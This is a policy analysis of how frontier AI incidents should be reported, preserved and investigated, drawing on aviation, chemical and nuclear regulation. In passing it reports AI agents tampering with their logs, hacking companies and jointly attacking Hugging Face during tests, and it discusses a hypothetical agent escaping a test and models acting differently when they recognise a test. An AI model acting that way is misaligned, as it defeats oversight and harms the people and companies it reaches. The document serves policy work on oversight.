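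The timetables are still worth borrowing. For frontier AI, a sensible rule would require a first notice within 24 hours if the event is continuing or the model's weights have left the developer's control, and within 72 hours otherwise. The developer would send updates whenever an important fact changed, and a fuller report after 30 days. More dangerous events would have a shorter deadline, without anyone having to decide whether a disruption was irreversible. The 24-hour notice would sometimes interrupt engineers who are still trying to contain a model, which is a good reason to keep it to a few sentences.

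### Preserving the logs

The first notice can safely be short only if the developer preserves the evidence behind it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission reasons that early signs of an incident are often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time the provider learns of the incident. Such losses can happen by accident, as when OpenAI wiped its agents' first message board.

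The Code requires companies to keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years, and CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA would require two years from the latest report. Both periods are long enough, but records can be lost before anyone realises that there has been an incident. A company that deletes logs after 30 days would have lost the record of the Philadelphia tip before detecting it, and could still comply with a duty to preserve whatever was left.

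An AI law therefore needs both a minimum period for keeping logs and a duty to preserve evidence after a suspected incident. Developers could keep all logs of their agents' actions for six months, which would have covered the visa applications of May 2026 that Anthropic disclosed in October. They would preserve everything relevant as soon as anyone suspected a reportable event, without waiting for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. This should include the agent's instructions and actions, the alerts and who saw them, and a copy of the exact version of the model, which engineers may otherwise replace within days.

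Logs also need protection from the models. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their logs, and Hoefer notes that the federal practices call for tamper-resistant ones. Keeping logs longer raises a minor objection about storage and a serious one about privacy, because customers' conversations would sit on a server for months longer than they otherwise might. Logs from internal tests raise far fewer privacy concerns and cover most of the incidents disclosed so far. A cautious drafter could start by requiring developers to keep those, and set a shorter period for customers' data. GovAI also wants regulators to specify which data developers must keep.

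### Four kinds of protection

Drafters use "safe harbour" loosely for several protections that do quite different things.

**Confidentiality** limits which officials may see a notice and what they may do with it. It protects trade secrets and keeps details of a weakness away from attackers.

California, New York and Illinois all grant an exemption from public records law. It blocks requests from the public but not a prosecutor's demand or a court order.

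**A limit on use** stops officials or litigants from using the notice against the company that sent it. CIRCIA's limit is unusually complete. Public bodies generally may not regulate or penalise a company based on information obtained solely from its report to CISA. Courts may not admit the report as evidence, and litigants may not demand it or drafts written only to prepare it. Filing a report doesn't waive the confidentiality of legal advice.

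**Immunity** goes furthest, by removing a penalty for the event itself. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is the standard example. A pilot who breaks a rule can send NASA a report, and NASA removes the names before adding it to a database. If the FAA later discovers the violation, it may still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

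- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the time when they knew or should have known about it.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. The aviation system is voluntary and mostly protects individuals, whereas an AI notice would be compulsory and come from a company. NASA can also remove names from reports because it has many pilots to learn from, but with only a handful of frontier developers, an official could often guess the sender from the description of the model. The FAA's separate programme for airlines is a closer precedent. An airline can avoid a fine if it discloses its own inadvertent violation before the FAA finds it, stops the violation at once and fixes the cause.

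### Why penalties alone may not produce honest notices

Rewarding a company for reporting an AI incident makes sense even when the law requires the report, because the company could often hide the incident instead.

Let *L* be what the event will cost the company once officials know about it, *F* the fine for hiding it, and *q* the chance that officials find out anyway. Reporting costs *L*. Silence costs *q* × (*L* + *F*) on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if:

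*F* > *L* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

If *L* is $10 million and *q* is 20% (both invented figures), the fine would have to exceed $40 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. With a $1 million fine, staying silent would cost a company $2.2 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would report only if a safe harbour cut its $10 million exposure by more than 78%.

If better logs and audits raise the chance of discovery to 50%, silence costs $5.5 million and a cut of a little over 45% is enough. Protection and detection are partial substitutes, so a government that gets better at finding hidden incidents can offer less protection. Real companies also worry about their reputations and about employees who might talk, both of which make silence riskier than the formula implies.

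### Do these protections shield companies from the public?

Critics can fairly object that a confidential notice lets a company satisfy the law without telling the people its model harmed. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta add that developers mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack someone, partly because the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent. If companies already face so little liability, the case for giving them immunity looks weak.

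That last point is strong against immunity and weaker against limits on use. A company may fear negligence claims, regulators abroad or a fall in its share price even if nobody can prosecute it for hacking, and a candid notice would help its opponents in all of these. The best reply to the broader objection is to protect the notice and leave the facts unprotected:

> No public body or litigant may use a first notice as evidence against a developer that sent it on time and in good faith. This section does not protect any log, message or other record that exists for another purpose.

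Under this clause, a hospital that an AI agent had hacked could still sue and obtain the logs, the engineers' messages and their testimony, but it could not present the company's first guess about the cause to a jury. CIRCIA makes the same distinction.

The reply is incomplete, because a victim who never hears about the incident cannot ask for the logs. To fix this, the developer should have to tell anyone whose systems or data its model reached, regardless of what it tells the government. The agency should also publish a summary of each serious incident that names the company, once the weakness is fixed or after a set period, such as six months. California's annual summary leaves the names out, so it is of little use to victims. A company should also lose its protection if it reports late, lies or leaves the same fault unrepaired.

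On those terms, it is worth keeping the first notice confidential at the start and limiting how it can be used. Full immunity is much harder to justify for companies, and should at most cover inadvertent near misses. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours before settling on one, which is wise because little is known about how they affect AI developers.

A law can make explicit, with no downside, that notifying the government of an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission takes this position on serious incident reports, though act legal doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

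### The federal process that began in October 2026

The United States is now building a notification system without a statute. In late September 2026, the White House released an accord with the heads of AI companies, which President Trump has called "morally binding". He also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

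In October the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the charter the group adopted at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build the system developers will use to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

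The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. They advise companies to score the severity of incidents in advance, rehearse their response, and set up a channel through which outsiders can report what an agent has done to them. Such a channel might have helped in Australia if companies could also have used it to contact outsiders. Other practices cover keeping evidence, telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies include near misses, which they define as events that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

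*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that all ten practices are voluntary. Some of the groundwork is also unfinished. The agencies list severity scores as future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, also lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as future work.

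Michael described progress on national reporting standards at the task force's 12 November meeting, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story. Members also discussed how critical infrastructure providers could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A blog post by the software vendor Emergent, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, describes advice to federal agencies to limit, for 12 months, the liability of AI companies that report. The Reuters story does not mention this advice. Even if the post is right, advice to federal agencies would not bind state attorneys general or private litigants, so a developer's lawyers would be unwise to rely on it.

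Existing protection may also lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields some defensive monitoring and supports the exchange of threat information between companies and government, was due to expire in December 2026. A company deciding whether to be candid must consider the law that will apply when someone sues, perhaps years later.

On 3 December the task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord is nonbinding, according to a description quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a new regulator for frontier AI within the Commerce Department, though one is still a discussion draft. For now, a developer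 that ignores the task force's demand for immediate disclosure risks displeasing the administration but does not violate any federal reporting statute written for frontier AI.

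## How aviation, chemical and nuclear regulators decide when to investigate

Once a notice arrives, officials have to decide whether to investigate. American agencies that oversee aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have made that decision for decades. Their rules differ mainly because some agencies know more than others about how disasters in their industries begin.

### Aviation: a list for notices and a duty for accidents

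The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but does not regulate airlines. Aircraft operators must notify it "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available" of any accident, and of any event on a list of serious incidents. The list appears in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2026), part of the online edition of US federal regulations. It includes many events that may injure nobody:

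- a failure of the flight controls;
- a fire in flight;
- a required crew member becoming too ill or injured to work;
- the loss of more than half of the cockpit's electronic displays;
- an airliner landing on a taxiway or the wrong runway;
- an intrusion onto a runway that forces a crew to act at once to avoid a collision.

The drafters judged in advance how close these kinds of events come to killing people, so the operator doesn't have to. A pilot only has to recognise that the aircraft has landed on a taxiway.

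"Accident" is a narrower term. It covers events between boarding and disembarking in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. Serious injuries include most broken bones and any injury that requires more than 48 hours in hospital. Substantial damage excludes dented skin and damage confined to one engine. An operator must notify the NTSB if an engine throws debris out through its side, but the event may not count as an accident.

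An aircraft operator must file a full report within ten days of an accident, but after a listed incident it must file one only if the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asks. Federal law requires the NTSB to investigate civil aircraft accidents, or to have someone else do so, but lets it decide how detailed each investigation should be. The NTSB may also investigate other incidents, but usually has no duty to.

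In both cases the operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight and voice recordings and the maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. This keeps the evidence intact while officials decide whether to investigate.

The international rule goes further. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, also requires countries to investigate "serious incidents" involving aircraft heavier than 2,250 kilograms. A serious incident is one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cite the Annex as a precedent for investigating near misses without assigning blame. (NASA's voluntary reporting system, with its immunity for pilots, is separate.)

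The Annex defines "high probability" through examples, such as a near collision that forces a crew to take avoiding action, and sets no number. Investigators can compare an event with the examples without calculating a probability, so in practice the test works much like the American list.

### Chemicals: the same harms for both decisions

The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates accidental releases of hazardous chemicals into the air. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting an accidental release* (2023), a plant's owner or operator must report a release within eight hours if it causes a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in property damage. A non-fatal injury is serious only if the person is admitted to hospital, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CSB's New Accidental Release Reporting Requirement*.

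The CSB's founding statute says the CSB "shall" investigate, or have someone else investigate, any release that causes one of the same three harms. Yet *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2022), the CSB's guidance for companies, warns that the CSB will not necessarily send a team to the site of a reportable release, because it weighs "a variety of factors". The CSB thus treats deployment as a choice, despite the word "shall". Drafters who want a binding duty to investigate should specify what the agency must do when it has more cases than its staff can handle.

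Companies tend to report less when the same test determines both when they must notify the government and when it may investigate, but the chemical rule reduces this problem in several ways. A death or a hospital admission is hard to dispute. The CSB expects a report to take less than ten minutes, allows 30 days to correct it and advises companies to report when unsure. Companies can't be punished for a report that turns out to be unnecessary. If a company fails to file a required report, the Environmental Protection Agency, not the CSB, can bring an enforcement action.

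Under this rule, the CSB can miss warnings. Suppose a tank ruptures, a toxic cloud drifts over an empty car park and the damage comes to $900,000. The company has no duty to report the release to the CSB, although another law may require it to notify someone else. Even if the CSB learned of the release another way, it could not investigate, because its guidance says it has no jurisdiction without one of the three harms. California's law has the same weakness for most AI incidents.

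### Nuclear notices in one, four or eight hours

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses America's reactors and requires notice of many events long before anyone is in danger. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (2026) sets three deadlines. These are the main events under each:

| Deadline | Events |
|---|---|
| One hour | The operator declares an emergency, or departs from the plant's operating limits under a special rule for emergencies |
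| Four hours | The plant's operating limits require a shutdown; the protection system activates while the reactor is running; the operator plans a news release about a safety event |
| Eight hours | A safety barrier is seriously degraded; a fault could have prevented a vital safety function; a contaminated person goes to an outside hospital |

The nuclear rule covers faults that "could have" disabled any of four functions: shutting down the reactor, removing heat, containing radioactive material and limiting the consequences of an accident. Without this list, "could have" would cover almost everything; with it, an engineer only has to judge whether a fault could have disabled one of the four. AI has no agreed equivalent, although the developer's ability to stop the model and to see what it is doing would be obvious candidates.

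Operators don't have to report a safety system that starts up as part of a planned test. This exemption closely resembles one for behaviour that an AI evaluation is designed to provoke. Operators also don't have to report the failure of a single component if a working backup could have done the same job. That prevents many trivial reports, but it relies on the operator being right that the backup would have worked.

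While an event continues, the operator must report immediately if conditions worsen, and must pass on any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". If the NRC asks, the operator must also keep a communication channel open with it.

Operators must report a cyberattack within one hour if it harmed a plant's safety, security or emergency functions, according to FindLaw (2025). They have four hours to report a near miss, meaning an attack that could have harmed those functions but did not.

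The NRC may soon stop requiring some nuclear notices. NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), a staff proposal from June of that year, would drop some of the non-emergency criteria. The staff had cautioned that cuts could "unacceptably degrade" the NRC's awareness of significant events, but accepted that an update could remove needless work. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) shows that the agency has since merged the proposal into a wider rule. At the start of September 2026, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 14 September for the proposed rule and 31 March 2027 for the final one. The rules the NRC issued in 2026 for new reactors keep the three deadlines.

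### How the NRC decides whom to send

A nuclear notice does not by itself trigger an investigation. NRC (2023) describes the separate test in Management Directive 8.3, its internal policy on investigating incidents. The directive provides for three levels of response:

- a special inspection, by one or more experts, usually from the NRC's regional office;
- an augmented inspection team, for more serious events;
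- an incident investigation team, which a senior manager leads and which is independent of the regional office.

As far as possible, the third kind of team consists of experts who have not been significantly involved in licensing or inspecting the plant. It looks for causes and leaves any assessment of rule violations to others. It must also consider whether the NRC's own conduct before and during the event was adequate.

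To choose among these responses, staff first check the event against a list of criteria, such as several failures in systems meant to limit an accident, an unexpected interaction between systems, repeated failures of safety equipment, or concerns about the operator's performance. A routine shutdown generally doesn't need this evaluation.

If the event meets any criterion, analysts estimate its *conditional core damage probability*. This is the chance that the event would have damaged the reactor's core, given what had already gone wrong and which equipment was unavailable. The estimate can be high even if the core was not damaged and nobody was hurt.

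NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023) explains how staff use the result. They normally send no extra inspectors if the estimate is below one in a million. The regional office must involve headquarters if it is one in 100,000 or higher. An estimate above one in 1,000 is in the highest band, which suggests sending an incident investigation team. The ranges for the different teams overlap on purpose so that managers can consider the estimate's uncertainty and what else they know about the event.

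At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the regional administrator decides whether to order a special inspection or, after consulting headquarters, send an augmented inspection team. The executive director for operations decides whether to send an incident investigation team. Staff generally file the decision and the reasons for it within seven days, and they must also justify a decision to send nobody. That last requirement would be valuable in an AI law because the agency couldn't ignore a notice without explaining why in writing.

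### An example with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A storm cuts a reactor off from the electricity grid while one of its two emergency diesel generators is out for repair. The reactor shuts down, the other generator starts and nobody is hurt. Suppose that the core would have been damaged only if three more things had gone wrong:

- the remaining generator had failed (a 4% chance);
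- a steam-driven pump, which can cool the core without electricity, had also failed (2%);
- the crew had not restored power in time (5%).

The conditional core damage probability is the product of the three:

0.04 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000

That is above one in 100,000, so the regional office has to consult headquarters, and the choice is probably between a special inspection and an augmented team. A full assessment would apply the same principle but add up many such chains of failures.

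If the same storm had struck with both generators working, the event would have looked the same from outside the plant, but damage would have required a fourth failure. If the second generator also had a 4% chance of failing, independently of the first, the estimate would fall to 0.0000016, or 1 in 625,000. The regional office could then decide without headquarters whether to send a special inspection.

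The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the generators fail independently. If both drew on the same contaminated fuel, the failure of one would make the failure of the other much more likely. If that raised the second generator's chance of failing from 4% to 30%, the estimate would become 0.000012, or about 1 in 83,000, high enough to involve headquarters again. The directive therefore tells staff to examine how much the answer depends on assumptions they have little confidence in.

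The NRC uses similar reasoning when it grades a problem after an event. When one reactor temporarily lost its cooling during an outage, the NRC noted "no actual safety consequence" in a letter, because operators restored cooling in time. It still gave the problem a preliminary rating above the lowest level of significance, based on the estimated increase in risk, though the event would not have counted under a test that required actual harm.

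### Harm, probability and the data behind them

| Regime | Notification threshold | Investigation trigger | Duty or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | An accident or a listed serious incident | An accident, meaning death, serious injury or substantial damage | A duty for accidents, with discretion over depth; generally a choice for other incidents |
| Annex 13 | Countries notify one another of accidents and serious incidents | An accident, or an incident with a high probability of one | A duty, limited for serious incidents to aircraft over 2,250 kg |
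| US chemicals | Death, inpatient hospital care or $1 million in damage | The same harms | A duty in the statute, but a choice in practice |
| US nuclear | Listed events, most of which require no harm | Listed criteria, then the estimated probability of core damage | A choice within written criteria, with recorded reasons |

The chemical regime uses harm to decide both when notice is required and when to investigate. American aviation rules use a list of warning signs for notices but harm for compulsory investigations. Annex 13 also considers probability, which it describes in words, and only the NRC expresses probability as a number.

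The NRC can do so because it has a defined bad outcome, damage to the core, and models of each plant that set out the chains of failures leading to it. It also has decades of records from tests and daily operation on how often pumps, valves and generators fail, so analysts can estimate the chance of a meltdown without having seen many.

Inspectors also supply facts for these estimates. In 2026 the NRC approved changes to its routine inspections that reflect a cut of about 38% in safety inspection resources, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. It is too early to tell whether the estimates will become less accurate, but a probability test needs people who can check the equipment's actual condition.

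NRC staff use written criteria when the agency's models can't produce a reasonable estimate, or when the models weren't built to cover the type of event, as with security events. Managers consider an incident investigation team if an intruder gets inside a plant's protected area, if tampering affects safety equipment, or if an event is "sufficiently complex, unique, or not well enough understood".

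### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The usual argument for borrowing incident rules from these industries is that their worst cases are similar to AI's. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and some biological research because each could kill thousands of people within months, and concludes that their incident rules are promising templates. Similar worst cases are a good reason to have a regime for investigating AI incidents, but they don't show which trigger will work. A trigger depends on what officials can find out in the first few days, which is very different for AI.

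Frontier AI offers few comparable incidents, because serious ones have been rare and the systems keep changing. An aircraft type flies for decades, while a developer may replace a model within months. Wei and Heim describe AI incident investigation and analysis as still immature.

AI developers can run far more tests than nuclear plant operators can. If a control works in every one of *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a monitor fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure, which a developer might run in a day.

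The reply is right about quantity, but the trials have to be independent and resemble real use. AI agents are often copies of one model, so they can share a fault, just as two generators can share bad fuel. Counting the OpenAI agents that jointly attacked Hugging Face as hundreds of separate trials would be a mistake. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

There is no generally accepted model of the steps by which an AI agent breaking into a server could lead to a disaster, or of how likely each step is. If analysts identified three steps but could estimate the probability of each only to within a factor of ten in either direction, the result could be 1,000 times too high or too low if all the errors pointed the same way. The NRC's whole scale, from one in a million to one in 1,000, spans only that same factor of 1,000. A single AI incident could therefore justify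 anything from no response to the largest team, depending on whose guesses the agency used.

As a partial substitute, Ortega proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose certain extreme risks. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. For example, the case might claim that the model can't help an amateur find and exploit a serious software flaw. If a user with no training did so with the model's help, it would be clear which part of the argument had failed.

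This gives investigators a starting point, but without probabilities. The developer also writes the safety case, so one with vague claims would produce few incidents. Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, though he notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal use.

The CSB considers plant operators best placed to understand what is happening at their own sites. An AI developer often can't see the results of its model's use. For example, it may see a model help someone with a weapon but never learn whether the person built it. Gomez and colleagues therefore argue that some events should lead to escalation before anyone confirms harm. These are events where the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party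 can see both the cause and the result. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's rules, which require notice of even a single case of smallpox.

Some AI harms also have no single event to investigate. Gomez and colleagues tried eight escalation criteria on ten incidents. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents with a clear link to AI, but poorly for harm that builds up across many small interactions. One of their examples is the roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users who, by OpenAI's figures, show possible signs of a mental health crisis. The criteria are meant for deciding when countries should coordinate, but an agency deciding when to open an inquiry would face the same difficulty. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would first have to count the same things in the same way.

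A failure rate is much less informative for an AI system than for a pump, because an AI system may be able to hide its failures. OpenAI's agents, for example, tried to tamper with logs. The closest nuclear parallel is therefore the NRC's approach to intruders and tampering, which uses written criteria and doesn't require a probability calculation. But the NRC wrote those criteria for fenced sites that it licenses and inspects, where a breach is usually easy to recognise. AI has no equivalent fence, so a drafter would have to specify which boundaries a model must not cross.

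## Choosing what unlocks an investigation of an AI developer

The nuclear trigger depends on probabilities that nobody can yet calculate for AI agents, so drafters of an AI law have to choose among rougher tests. The five realistic ones are harm to people, financial loss above a set sum, an estimate of risk, a pattern of related events, and the regulator's reasoned discretion. The sample clauses and sums below are invented, and "event" means anything the developer has already had to notify the government about.

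### Five triggers and how to stay below them

Harm to people is the easiest trigger to write:

> The agency shall investigate an event if a frontier model's conduct caused a death or an injury that required a hospital stay.

The agency would have to prove both the injury and its cause. Hospital records would prove the injury. The cause is harder to prove because a person's actions often come between the model's output and the injury, as when a user asks for dangerous advice and then follows it. A company could keep this trigger from being met for months just by disputing the cause, without hiding anything.

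A financial trigger replaces the injury with a sum:

> The agency may investigate an event if it caused losses of more than $10 million.

The victim or the developer would hold most of the figures the agency needs. A developer could keep the total down by counting stolen funds but not the cost of rebuilding servers, or by treating one attack on 40 customers as 40 events. The EU's DORA regulation for finance makes this harder by using several measures, so a company that understates one figure may still exceed the threshold for another. Gomez and colleagues list some of these thresholds: more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, and a financial impact above €100,000.

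A trigger based on estimated risk doesn't require any loss:

> The agency may investigate an event if the loss it could have caused, multiplied by the probability of that loss, exceeds $5 million.

Here the agency has to produce an estimate and defend it against a company that knows the model far better. The company can hire experts who produce a lower estimate, and it has a reason to avoid tests that might raise the estimate. A drafter could shift some of the burden to the company by letting the agency rely on any reasonable estimate unless the company rebuts it with test results.

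Small events can also add up to a warning:

> The agency may investigate if a developer has had three or more events within 12 months that appear to share a cause.

The agency would have to show that the events are connected, which it could sometimes do from the notices alone. A developer could avoid the trigger by describing each event in different terms or by putting several into one notice, so the agency should decide which events belong together. Three is also a low number for a developer that runs thousands of agents, so this trigger works only if the notification threshold has already excluded trivial events.

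The last option leaves the decision to the regulator:

> The agency may investigate an event if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an investigation would reveal a serious danger. It shall record its reasons within seven days, whether or not it investigates.

The agency only has to show that it has reasonable grounds. A company can't arrange to stay just below a threshold that isn't fixed, but it can lobby the agency, and an agency that relies on the company for voluntary briefings may hesitate to upset it. The clause therefore requires the agency to give reasons if it decides not to investigate, as the NRC's policy does.

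### A breach that cost nothing

Suppose an agent escapes from a test, breaks into a company that settles payments between banks and gains administrator access. The test ends, the agent stops and nobody loses any money. Analysts later estimate that there was a 1% chance of the agent halting payments, which would have cost $1 billion. The expected loss is:

0.01 × $1,000,000,000 = $10,000,000

| Trigger | Does it catch the breach? |
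|---|---|
| Death or a hospital stay | No |
| Losses above $10 million | No, because the actual loss was zero |
| Expected loss above $5 million | Yes, if the 1% estimate survives a challenge |
| Three related events in 12 months | Only if the developer has had two others like it |
| Reasoned discretion | Yes, if the agency chooses to act |

The 1% estimate depends heavily on guesswork. Suppose the analysts reached it by multiplying three guesses: a 20% chance that the agent could have moved from the administrator account to the payment system, a 10% chance that it would then have disrupted payments, and a 50% chance that staff would have failed to restore them in time. If the company persuades the agency to lower the last figure to 25%, the expected loss falls to $5 million and no longer exceeds the threshold.

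If each guess could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the probability of disaster could be as low as 0.04% or as high as 18%. (The last guess can't exceed 100%.) The expected loss is then between about $370,000 and $180 million, a range that includes the $5 million threshold.

Uncertainty is not a good reason to ignore the breach, though. If analysts think that 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure, the average is 3.7% and the expected loss is $37 million, more than the original estimate. A company could fairly complain that the less the agency knows, the stronger its case becomes. That complaint would be convincing if the agency were using the estimate to justify a fine, but it is much weaker when the agency is only using it to justify finding out more.

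An investigation can't save any of the $10 million, because that danger has passed. It is worth its cost only if it prevents a repeat or teaches other developers something. Suppose the same fault would cause two more breaches like this one, and an investigation has a 40% chance of finding a fix that the company would have missed. The investigation is then worth 0.4 × 2 × $10 million, or $8 million, which would justify spending $3 million on it. If the chance of disaster in each breach is 0.1% instead of 1%, the investigation is worth only $800,000, and the agency should probably leave the matter to the company. The likelihood that the fault will recur therefore matters as much as how bad the first event could have been.

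### The case for waiting until someone is hurt

A harm-based trigger would ignore the payments breach, and there are respectable reasons for accepting that.

A trigger such as a death is clear and therefore hard to abuse. An official who dislikes a company could much more easily claim to have "reasonable grounds" to investigate it. The risk of abuse matters for AI because governments buy from frontier developers, depend on them and quarrel with them, sometimes all at once. A company that refuses a government contract should not have to fear that its next minor incident will lead to an investigation.

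Limiting investigations also protects trade secrets, because fewer people see them. Investigators may need to see how a company trains its models, what its unreleased models can do and where its defences are weak. Each additional person who sees this material increases the risk that it leaks to a rival or a foreign government.

Investigators are scarce. If an agency has six, and each inquiry takes three of them four months, it can complete six inquiries a year. If it receives 200 notices a year, it can investigate only 3% of them, whatever the law allows. Under a harm test, the agency at least uses its investigators on cases that everyone agrees are serious.

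The best argument for a harm test is that it encourages candour, because a company can report a near miss knowing that the notice can't bring an inquiry. Under a wider test, if 200 notices led to six inquiries, each notice would have a 3% chance of bringing one. If an inquiry cost the company $5 million in disruption and legal fees, a notice that takes a few hours to write would cost it $150,000 on average. A high threshold for investigations could therefore help a legislature set a very low one for notices.

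Even then, the protection is incomplete. If a model later causes a death, a company that had sent three notices about the same fault would have supplied evidence that it knew about it. Limits on how officials and litigants can use a first notice would help with this under any of the five triggers.

### The case against

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) reports, among other insights from a roundtable, that people detect incidents too late and that specialists disagree about whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive.

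The most common objection to a harm trigger is that harm depends on luck, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Defenders can reply that most law works this way. Investigators examine a driver who runs a red light and kills someone much more thoroughly than one who runs it and hits no one, and over thousands of drivers the crashes give them a fair sample of bad driving.

That reply works well for cars but poorly for frontier AI. If each breach like the one at the payments company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, an average of 99 harmless breaches will occur before the first disaster. Under a harm trigger, the disaster would be the first case investigators could study. That is tolerable for a car crash but not for an event that kills thousands.

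Waiting for harm can also delay an investigation by months, and sometimes the developer never sees the harm. Someone who steals a model's weights in March may not use them until November. An earlier investigation may help prevent harm, even though stopping a dangerous model is the job of an emergency order. Officials need facts to justify an order, and before anyone is hurt, an investigation may be the only way to get them.

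It can also be hard to establish that an AI caused a harm. Gomez and colleagues found that for psychological harm from chatbots, nobody can tell from a single conversation whether the harm would have occurred without the AI. Drafters can reduce this difficulty by requiring reasonable suspicion of a link instead of proof, and an agency should be able to open an inquiry on that basis. But the harm test then loses some of the clarity that made it attractive, because a company can dispute whether a suspicion is reasonable more easily than it can dispute that someone died.

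Finally, the company often measures the harm itself. Gomez and colleagues describe a "detection asymmetry" in which developers see most of the early signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them, while the people who could assess the harm can't see what caused it. Defenders can answer that coroners, hospitals and insurers keep their own records. That answer is strong for deaths but weak for stolen data, because the developer's logs may be the only record of what an agent copied.

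On balance, an agency should have to investigate when harm has occurred, but it should also be allowed to investigate when none has. The argument about scarce staff supports letting an agency decline cases, but not forbidding it to take one it thinks important. The argument about candour is stronger, and it justifies requiring more than the notice itself before an investigation begins.

### An escalation framework and its ten test cases

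The eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues tried on ten incidents are meant for deciding when countries should coordinate, but many of the same facts bear on whether to open an investigation. An assessor goes through them in order:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, without waiting for harm.
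4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones inside a set period? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing the incident require other countries' help?
7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness others may share?

Each incident is escalated, prompts an alert or is discarded. Of the ten test cases, five were escalated, two prompted alerts and three were discarded.

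One escalated case was a campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up espionage against infrastructure in several countries. One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database and obtain about 1.5 million authentication tokens. The Moltbook incident met the near-miss criterion, but a harm-based trigger would have missed it because little harm had followed.

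At the peak, users of xAI's Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised deepfakes an hour without the consent of the people in them. The framework escalated this case only because its fourth criterion, on patterns, applies to the images as a group.

That success is less solid than it looks, because it must have depended partly on the assessors' judgement. The severity test requires level 4, and the paper reports that the deepfakes and the psychological harm from chatbots passed it because of their combined harm. But it also reports that neither case reached level 4 in any single category when scored against the scale's own numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for adding those scores up.

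The framework's opening question about causation would also be a mistake in a trigger for investigations. The framework excluded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. That may be right for deciding whether to alert other governments. But an investigator would want to find out whether a model helped, and an agency that had to know this first could not open the investigation.

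The tests also give little idea of how many false alarms the framework would produce, because its designers chose ten notable incidents to cover the main areas of risk and did not run it on a few hundred routine ones.

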